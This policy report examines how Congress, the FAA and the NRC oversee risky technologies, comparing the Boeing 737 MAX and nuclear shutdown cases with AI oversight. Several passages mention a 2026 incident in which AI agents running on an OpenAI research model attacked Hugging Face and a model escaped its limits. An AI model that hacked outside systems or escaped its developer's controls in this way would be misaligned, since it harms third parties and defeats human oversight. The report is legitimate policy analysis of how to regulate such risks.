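| Committee | Part of AI it has taken up | Committee staff |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Chatbots | 88 |
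| House Foreign Affairs | Chip exports and Nvidia | 71 |
| House Homeland Security | Models' hacking ability; the OpenAI breach | 63 |
| House Judiciary | Alleged censorship of AI | 70 |
| House Oversight | AI and American power | 85 |
| House Science | The Commerce Department institute that houses CAISI | 44 |
| Senate Banking | Chip smuggling and Nvidia | 50 |
| Senate Commerce | Competition with China; a national AI framework | 71 |
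| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Rogue agents and the OpenAI breach | 105 |
| Senate Judiciary | Licensing; chatbots and children | 136 |

Even one committee can spread its attention thinly. A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, members asked about Mythos, but also about federal workers' use of chatbots, fake pornographic images, AI in the war with Iran, and how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the ranking member, said he did not "have faith in this institution" to set sensible limits. All these subjects deserve attention, but a committee that covers them together will learn little about any one company's tests.

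The division of work in Congress can be accidental. Josh Hawley ran the Senate's inquiry into the OpenAI breach from a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The same parent committee includes the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which beat Backpage in court and whose chair can issue subpoenas alone. Hawley could not, so running the inquiry from his subcommittee made it harder to compel OpenAI to produce records.

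It also separated the people gathering evidence from the committees that would probably write the legislation. A bill making developers liable for an agent's hacking would probably go to the Judiciary Committee, and one requiring them to report incidents to CAISI to Commerce. Staff on those committees would have to learn about the breach from colleagues or investigate it themselves. OpenAI received at least five separate sets of questions or requests from members of Congress between 31 July and 10 September. Several covered the same ground, and no single investigator had the authority to combine them and follow up.

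The best argument for overlapping jurisdiction is that a company cannot end congressional scrutiny by winning over one committee chair. The Senate Commerce Committee has the strongest claim to rules for frontier models. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the committee's members were negotiating a bill that OpenAI supported, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and some critics feared it would let the industry police itself. If Commerce had held exclusive jurisdiction, there might have been no Senate hearing on the breach. Hawley ran two AI inquiries, each from a different committee, which is good evidence for keeping some overlap.

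A select committee could build expertise without taking jurisdiction from existing committees. The House created one on competition with China in 2023, and it helped question Jensen Huang. Such a committee usually cannot send bills to the floor, so the standing committees would still have to act on what it found.

### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the previous quarter (Quartz, 2026). Larger technology companies spend more, though on many subjects besides AI. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

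Election spending was much larger, and some of it came from supporters of regulation. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, accounted for most of it. Leading the Future favors light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First favors stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

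Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Public First Action, the non-profit associated with the other network, said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given that side millions of dollars on condition that the money does not go to elections, which leaves the group free to spend it on advocacy.

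AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's law on frontier developers, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

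Some political money supports AI regulation, as the spending for Bores shows, so one campaigner for regulation was wrong to tell the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Congress oversees Anthropic too, and members who benefit from money from the company or its executives may hesitate to question it as firmly as they question OpenAI.

There appears to be no research yet on whether money from the AI industry affects oversight of AI companies. Older research on other industries suggests looking for an effect in committee work. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes, and most of the results showed no significant effect. But votes are probably a poor measure of influence on oversight, because a chair can decline to hold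 a hearing without a vote. *Buying Time* (Hall and Wayman, 1990) found that contributions were associated with how actively House members worked in committee on the donors' behalf.

Donors also get better access. Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran an experiment in which a campaign group asked congressional offices to meet with constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the office knew that the constituents were donors. OpenAI is important enough to get meetings without donating, so the finding probably matters more for smaller groups competing for the same staff's time. None of this research shows that money stopped a committee from subpoenaing OpenAI. Fear of losing to China or lack of interest would explain the absence of a subpoena equally well.

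### Do investigations change conduct?

Most of the evidence concerns the executive branch. Kriner and Schickler, in *Investigating the President* (2016), found that investigations lowered presidents' approval ratings and sometimes led them to change policy. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) found that problems at federal agencies were less likely to recur if they were raised at oversight hearings.

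Some of this should apply to companies, which also care about their reputations. But committees have less leverage over a company than over an agency, whose officials expect to face the same members next year. A hearing alone can therefore probably do less to a company than the findings on agencies imply, and the inquiry into chatbots and children also suggests this.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) took a more favourable view of thin staffing, arguing that Congress sensibly prefers to wait for affected people to complain ("fire alarms") instead of inspecting everything itself ("police patrols"). This works well for chatbots, because parents can complain, but badly for a model that escapes its limits on its developer's own computers, because employees may be the only people who could complain.

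### What more staff would have changed

Better staff could have prompted a chair to ask about Astra before its release, and would have helped Congress use the answers. Reading logs also takes expertise, and few committees could have analyzed the transcripts from the breach as the METR and Redwood researchers did. AI tools could speed up this work, though a committee would be unwise to rely on OpenAI's own models to examine OpenAI's records.

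Staff numbers cannot explain the lack of subpoenas. Greg Casar's office helped produce 23 detailed questions without any of the majority's resources, and drafting a subpoena for answers a company has already refused to give takes very little staff time. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee had 93 staff in 2013, shortly before it investigated Backpage, and 105 in 2022.

More congressional staff would probably not have changed any release decision on record, but they might have changed the legislation. If a few experts had been working since 2023 on which tests a model should pass, they could have given senators a licensing bill to vote on.

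## Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX and the power to ground aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, can ground aircraft. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. A House committee then spent 18 months investigating why the FAA had approved the aircraft, and Congress rewrote parts of the certification law. The FAA and the committee worked at such different speeds that their contributions are fairly easy to distinguish. The FAA stopped the aircraft from flying, though later than it should have, and the committee explained how the FAA had come to approve it.

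### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes three kinds of approval an airliner needs before it carries passengers. A type certificate approves the design, based on engineering data, inspections and tests. A production certificate lets the manufacturer build that design for delivery. An airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the approved design.

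A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely. If a manufacturer's changes to a design are not too extensive, the FAA can amend the existing certificate instead of investigating the whole aircraft again. The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX, the twelfth model derived from it, by amendment in March 2017. After delivery, airlines must report serious failures and defects, and the FAA can order them to inspect or repair aircraft.

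The FAA delegates some of its certification work. Federal aviation agencies have used private individuals to examine and test aircraft since the 1920s, and a programme the FAA set up in 2005 lets companies take on this role. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to act independently of it.

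The FAA defends delegation as a way to save its own experts for new and safety-critical technology. In 2021 its certification service had only about 1,350 staff for some 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40. Congress generally encouraged delegation. In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, it passed a law requiring the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

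### What the FAA did not know about the MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again.

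Pilots fought the software in this way on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

In 2012, six years before the first crash, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

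In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. In March 2016 Boeing gave the software more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours the company got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who gave permission did not know about the redesign, but the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request. That September the FAA delegated certification of the flight-control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing.

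Boeing had a strong financial reason to make the MAX seem familiar. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 of the aircraft, a discount of at least $1 million on each one if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model.

Much of Boeing's silence was legal. The company had no duty to report the simulator result, and a draft FAA review in early 2019 found that the certification of MCAS had complied with the rules. The agency first saw in full how the software worked during that review.

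### The grounding and the return to service

The FAA had good reason to ground the MAX after the first crash. In late 2018 its analysts estimated that the aircraft would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit of 0.1. Without a software fix, they expected about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with repeated nose-down commands. It judged that these instructions would contain the risk until July 2019, while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash happened in March 2019.

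China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. On 11 March, a day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA was still telling foreign regulators to expect design changes by April. It issued its emergency order grounding the aircraft on 13 March.

Boeing then could not return the MAX to service in the United States until the FAA was satisfied, which took 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. A board of American, Canadian, Brazilian and European regulators also recommended that pilots learn about MCAS and practise similar emergencies in a simulator. The FAA approved the modified aircraft and revised training in November 2020.

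The House committee may have influenced pilot training. It made the simulator result public at a hearing on 30 October 2019, and ten weeks later Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training. But regulators were already reviewing how pilots should train, so Boeing might have had to accept the change anyway.

### The House investigation

Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, chaired the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee and opened its investigation within days of the Ethiopian crash. The committee held five hearings, sent 23 letters, conducted two dozen official interviews and received about 600,000 pages of records. The page numbers on Boeing's documents run past 552,000, which suggests most of the records came from the company.

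No committee has obtained anything like this from a frontier developer. Boeing had a strong reason to cooperate with Congress because it was facing lawsuits and public anger over 346 deaths and needed the government's permission to sell its most important product again. OpenAI had no such reason when Greg Casar asked for its logs in August 2026, because it did not need anyone's approval to release GPT-6 Astra.

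The interviews showed what individual managers had known. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, admitted that when he approved the 2016 redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told staff he was not familiar with the details of his agency's forecast of 15 crashes. The senators investigating the Hugging Face breach similarly wanted OpenAI's managers to say who had allowed testing to resume, but apparently never got an answer.

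A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the authorised representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft FAA survey of its own staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing, including over lightning protection on the 787.

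The investigation was slow. The MAX had been grounded for almost a year when the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure released its preliminary findings on 6 March 2020 (*House Transportation Committee Issues Preliminary Investigative Findings*, 2020). The final report followed in September. The FAA was partly responsible for the delay. Seventeen months after the first request, the committee called the agency's production of records "inexplicably slow". The Transportation Department let staff read the draft MCAS review but would not give them a copy.

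Democratic staff wrote the final report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Some of its language is heated, but its central findings do not depend on trusting the Democrats. The Transportation Department's inspector general also described pressure on Boeing's delegated employees, and an international panel of aviation authorities, convened by the FAA, recommended a review to make sure those employees did not face such pressure.

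### What entered the law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. The table matches the committee's findings with provisions described by Elias and in AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*.

| What the committee found | What the law did |
|---|---|
| Boeing employees felt pressure while doing the FAA's checks | Made it unlawful to pressure them or interfere with their duties |
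| The FAA delegated too much and supervised it poorly | Ordered major changes to delegation and an independent review of Boeing's programme |
| Boeing made faulty assumptions about how fast pilots would react | Told the FAA to update its rules on flight-deck design and human behaviour |
| Boeing dismissed or mishandled its engineers' safety concerns | Required manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems and strengthened whistleblower protections |
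| The FAA let the MAX keep flying despite its own risk estimate | Ordered a review of the method behind the estimate |

Congress also repealed two provisions of its 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to certify aircraft faster. The House committee shares credit for these reforms with the inspector general, accident investigators and the international panel, which had recommended some of them, and with the Senate Commerce Committee's staff, which produced its own report. But the House committee contributed much of the evidence from inside Boeing, and the two committees were the only investigators that could also write legislation.

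The reforms took years to carry out. At a Senate hearing in March 2023, the FAA's acting head said the agency had met over 60% of the law's requirements, and senators complained about the pace, as reported in AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform*. In later testimony to the House committee, the FAA said Congress had since extended several provisions and added annual training for employees with delegated authority.

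### The door-plug failure of January 2024

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded MAX 9s with the same kind of panel, pending inspection. Later that month it also barred Boeing from increasing MAX production, which limited the company to 38 aircraft a month.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, then chaired by Richard Blumenthal, heard from whistleblowers in April. One was Ed Pierson, a former supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory who had testified to the House committee in 2019. In 2018, months before the first crash, Pierson had warned a Boeing manager that production pressure was damaging quality and said he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". The public learned more about conditions in Boeing's factories from the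 hearing, but it could not have prompted the FAA's restrictions, which had come about three months earlier.

The failure also showed a gap in the reforms. The 2020 law mainly concerned how the FAA approves designs, while the door plug came off because of a manufacturing error. The FAA could still act at once because its powers over production and individual aircraft did not depend on Congress having foreseen the problem.

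Those powers still constrained Boeing nearly three years later. The FAA raised the monthly cap to 42 in 2025 and in May 2026 backed an increase to 47, according to Shepardson (2026) in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*. Boeing wants to reach 52 in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. But it has struggled to make enough wings even for 47, as Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported. The FAA has added Boeing's new 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington, to the company's production certificate, but as of 23 November Boeing still had to complete an audit before delivering aircraft from there, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

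The FAA has returned some delegated authority to Boeing. It had withdrawn the company's right to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued them in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA found that the two were producing comparable results, and in July 2026 it fully restored Boeing's authority to issue the certificates. The test was sensible because it let the FAA compare Boeing's judgement with its own before relying on it. Shepardson quotes the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, as wanting the agency to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process". Closer collaboration could improve the flow of information, but the House committee had described an agency already too willing to accommodate Boeing.

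### What an AI regulator would lack

The case for copying this system is that frontier developers, like aircraft manufacturers, know far more about their products than anyone else. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that requiring approval is well suited to that problem, and that the stages of building frontier models are similar enough across developers that a regulator could place checkpoints between them. But the FAA also relies on agreed standards, decades of data and the ability to find every aircraft.

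The most serious problem is the lack of a standard for acceptable failure. Aviation regulators expect the chance of a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that society has not agreed on acceptable failure rates for many uses of AI, and calls for a public process to set them. Choosing what to measure is also harder for AI, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes, and models change so quickly that a test can soon be out of date. OpenAI has defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, but this measures what a model can do, not how often its safeguards may fail.

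The MAX also shows that a regulator may not enforce a numerical limit. The FAA had a clear limit and an estimate far above it, but it still kept the aircraft flying. An AI regulator with agreed standards would need the independence to enforce them even when a company promised that a fix was coming.

The FAA's estimates depend on a long record of flights and accidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) contrasts the long-established databases of the FAA and NASA with the much newer AI Incident Database. AI developers have some of the figures needed for similar estimates. Anthropic searched its records in July 2026 and found about one incident in every 47,000 test runs. A regulator could begin to compare such counts if it collected them from every developer and made sure that each company was looking for the same kinds of incidents.

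Aviation also has an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate airlines or manufacturers. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators tend to politicise them. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood could study only the period OpenAI had chosen. An investigator with the Board's independence and a legal right to the evidence could have started with the first signs in May.

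The power to ground aircraft is the part of aviation oversight that applies best to AI, at least for models that run on a developer's own servers. The FAA had to stop aircraft belonging to many airlines, whereas Anthropic itself shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. A regulator could not shut off a model whose weights are public, because anyone may have a copy. A sudden shutdown could also harm customers who depend on a model for important work.

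A regulator could also oversee models before their release. The FAA issues experimental certificates, case by case, for aircraft used in research and development, so a manufacturer needs permission even to fly a prototype. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell. Rules that applied only at public release would not have covered that model.

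These differences weaken the argument that Congress must settle on a standard for every model before it creates a regulator. Approving a model in advance requires a good test of its safety, but ordering a company to stop after a serious incident requires much less. The regulator would have more difficulty deciding later whether the model was safe enough to return. The FAA could check Boeing's redesign against detailed rules, but when Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days, it left senators still asking in August what standards it had used.

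### When the regulator relies on the company

An AI regulator would probably have to rely on developers at least as much as the FAA relied on Boeing, because developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models. The regulator would therefore be tempted to delegate work to them, which could be reasonable for routine checks.

The FAA's mistake with MCAS was to let Boeing decide how new and important the software appeared. Delegation was supposed to free the FAA's experts for novel systems, but Boeing described MCAS as an extension of something familiar, so the experts gave it too little attention. An AI developer could similarly describe a new model as a minor update to one a regulator had already approved. Some updates would be minor, and a full review of each would cause long delays, but the regulator would need enough evidence to judge for itself which ones were minor.

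*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes from the MAX case that outside auditors must be independent of the AI companies they assess. Some AI bills would use private auditors, which might be easier to staff than a large agency. But *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which favours private regulators under government supervision, uses the same case to warn that governments face intense pressure to hand over their duties and then spend too little on supervising the results. An auditor that depends on a developer for future work may also feel some of the pressure that Boeing's representatives described.

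A regulator could adapt the FAA's alternating weeks into a cheaper safeguard. It could repeat a sample of each developer's safety tests with its own staff, and let the company do more of the work only while the results agreed. That would expose careless or dishonest testing. It would not have exposed Boeing's simulator result, because the FAA did not know about the test. The regulator would therefore also need a law requiring companies to disclose their most worrying findings.

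## Nuclear power: operating licences, resident inspectors and a committee with unusual powers

Between 1946 and 1977, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came close to sharing control of a dangerous technology. It had a legal right to know what the government's nuclear agency was doing, handled almost all nuclear legislation and could block some decisions before they took effect. Congress abolished it partly because it had become an advocate for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed and inspected American nuclear plants since 1975. Unlike the committee, it can order a company to shut down a reactor, though it has been reluctant to do so.

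### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created both the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the agency it oversaw, the Atomic Energy Commission. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) calls it the only permanent joint committee in modern times with authority over legislation, and cites scholars who thought it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

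The act required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and told every other agency to supply nuclear information on request. The committee shared little of what it learned. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri served for 18 years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971.

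Every House or Senate bill mainly about atomic energy went to the joint committee, which sent identical reports to both chambers. If the chambers passed different versions, members of the committee negotiated the compromise. The committee had about 20 staff on average, which was at first twice as many as most committees could employ, and it could also borrow the Commission's experts.

From 1951 the committee also had a form of veto. Before the Commission could exchange secret nuclear data with another country, it had to submit the proposal to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Later laws extended this requirement to other decisions, including some long-term electricity contracts. The committee seldom needed to block anything, because the Commission usually consulted it first. Since the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983, Congress cannot give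 a new committee the power to block such decisions.

Much of the committee's influence came from circumstances. It was fairly passive for its first three years. Most other members of Congress did not understand nuclear technology, so they tended to accept the committee's judgement. The committee's members agreed that the country should develop nuclear power quickly and pushed a more cautious Commission to expand its programmes. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the agency.

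That shared enthusiasm became a liability in the 1970s, as more people worried about reactor safety and nuclear waste. Critics objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave its regulatory work to the NRC. The joint committee faced a similar charge. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished the committee the following year.

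The committee's history is another reason to keep some overlap between the committees that deal with AI. If Congress had only one AI committee, the members who chose to serve on it might share the industry's hopes, and nobody else in Congress would know enough to challenge them.

The right to information is easier to copy. The US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* subchapter still requires the NRC to keep its congressional committees "fully and currently informed". Congress could impose the same duty on the agencies that test frontier models, but it would achieve less than it did in 1946. The government then controlled nearly all nuclear work, so the agency's information covered almost everything. Developers now hold most of the information about their models, so a committee would learn only what developers had told the government.

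### How the NRC licenses and inspects a plant

A company traditionally needed a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating licence to run it. Since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together. The first operating licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC has granted many 20-year extensions. The agency also licenses the people who operate the reactor, and a company must apply for a licence amendment before it makes certain changes to the plant.

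In 2004, the NRC had about 2,900 employees and oversaw 104 power reactors at 65 locations, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). That is about 45 employees per location, though some dealt with other uses of nuclear material. The companies it regulated paid $546 million of its $626 million budget through fees. Frontier developers could afford to fund a regulator of that size, since they spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

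The NRC bases at least one inspector at every operating plant. These resident inspectors check maintenance, fuel handling, emergency plans and the operators' qualifications, and specialists from regional offices and headquarters carry out further inspections. A plant's staff typically write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. The NRC cannot follow up on every report, so it concentrates on the equipment that matters most for safety.

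Since 2000 the NRC has graded inspection findings by how much they reduce a plant's margin of safety, from green for the least serious, through white and yellow, to red for the most. The company has to fix even a minor problem, but the agency may take no formal action. For a serious problem, the agency can issue an order that changes, suspends or revokes the licence. In 2004 it could also fine a company up to $120,000 per violation per day.

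Companies must give the NRC complete and accurate information. In fiscal year 2003 the agency proposed fines totalling $120,000 against two of them for failing to do so. A frontier developer that gives Congress an incomplete answer to a letter faces no such penalty.

### The shutdown order at Peach Bottom

As of 2004, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. On 24 March 1987 it received a tip that control room operators there were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the only reactor running at the plant to shut down within 36 hours. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) states that operators had slept or been inattentive at times for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known.

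The legal basis for the order was that the NRC "no longer had reasonable assurance" of safe operation, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The agency did not have to show that an accident was likely. An earlier GAO report, also called *Nuclear Regulation*, found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or the company should do after a shutdown.

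The plant stayed closed for two years. The company retrained its operators and replaced the high-backed chairs in the control room with less comfortable ones. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators, its first against individuals, according to the newspaper's *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

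These penalties were much harsher than the $485,000 in fines the company had paid over the same plant between 1970 and 1987. Those fines had evidently not been enough to change how it ran the control room. The NRC discovered the problem only after a tip, even though it already had resident inspectors. An AI regulator with inspectors inside every developer would still need to protect whistleblowers.

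### The order the NRC did not issue at Davis-Besse

In early 2001 inspectors at a plant in South Carolina found cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack spread all the way around a nozzle, the nozzle could shoot out and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 American reactors of the same general type. The operators of the 12 most at risk had to either inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

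By late November, only Davis-Besse in Ohio had neither inspected its nozzles nor agreed an inspection date with the NRC. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant shut down to refuel at the end of March 2002. All six similar reactors already had known cracks. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December, and the head of the reactor office wrote that without an inspection, "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured".

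The order was ready, but on 27 November a senior NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. FirstEnergy proposed shutting down by 16 February, running the reactor slightly cooler until then and dedicating an operator to emergency cooling. The NRC inspector general's *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002) describes two votes at a staff meeting the next day. In the first, three people still favoured issuing the order. The second vote was only on whether a serious accident was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The NRC accepted the offer.

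After the shutdown, FirstEnergy found the cracks that the NRC had predicted. It also found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid that nobody at the agency had been looking for, where boric acid in the leaking water had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to withstand the pressure, still held back the cooling water. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have failed within another 2 to 13 months.

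The inspector general concluded that the delay was due largely to a desire to save FirstEnergy money. The agency also seemed to have required absolute proof of a safety problem, although the law allowed it to act if it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. Staff did not write down their reasons for accepting the February date until a year later.

The NRC's commissioners rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), replied that the bulletin had always allowed a later date if a company could justify it, and that staff had agreed unanimously that the delay was safe. The cracks were within the range they had predicted. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that no one at the NRC knew about, but conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

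Meserve was right that the corrosion alone does not make the decision unreasonable, but GAO found problems with the evidence the staff had at the time. The NRC had put the annual chance of a nozzle failure that caused a serious leak at about 1 in 50, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Together, these gave an annual chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500, which was above the level the agency generally accepted. GAO's consultants thought this estimate was too low and highly uncertain. The NRC had also misunderstood FirstEnergy's offer of a "dedicated" operator, because the company intended that person to keep doing other work.

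The resident inspectors had seen signs of the corrosion, including acid deposits on the lid and clogged air filters. They did not realise what these meant and did not fully report them. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a federal criminal investigation into false statements to the NRC about the reactor.

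The unissued order still led FirstEnergy to close the plant six weeks earlier than planned, and the company's president told the inspector general that it would have closed the plant sooner if the NRC had insisted. The reactor could not restart without the agency's approval, which came in March 2004. The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. When OpenAI found signs of trouble before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its own managers decided whether to resume testing, and no outside official could overrule them.

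An official with that power would have faced much the same problem as the NRC. The agency wanted proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown, but could get it only by shutting the reactor down. OpenAI's early warnings were also ambiguous, and the full extent of the agents' activity became clear only after a long investigation. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to close a plant, but the NRC said its existing guidance was sufficient. A law on AI would work better if it specified how much evidence a regulator needs to order a pause.

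### What licensing costs

The usual objection to nuclear-style licensing is that it made nuclear power too expensive to build. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of an American plant. Some rules changed during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. More recently, NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC review. The agency certified it in January 2023, six years after NuScale applied.

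Regulation does not explain all of the cost. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but the second did not enter service until 2024, after the main contractor had gone bankrupt and the cost had more than doubled. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project ten months after the NRC certified the design, because the expected price of its electricity had risen and too few utilities had signed up. Weak oversight can also be expensive, as Davis-Besse shows.

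Cohen's argument is strongest against rules that change after a company has committed its money. AI developers would often face that problem, since the tests for dangerous abilities are still changing. A regulator could reduce it by applying new requirements only to future models, except in an emergency.

Congress and the President have both pressed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the agency to revise its mission statement to say that its regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and the agency cut its hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors as a result of the Act. In May 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and required it to rewrite its rules.

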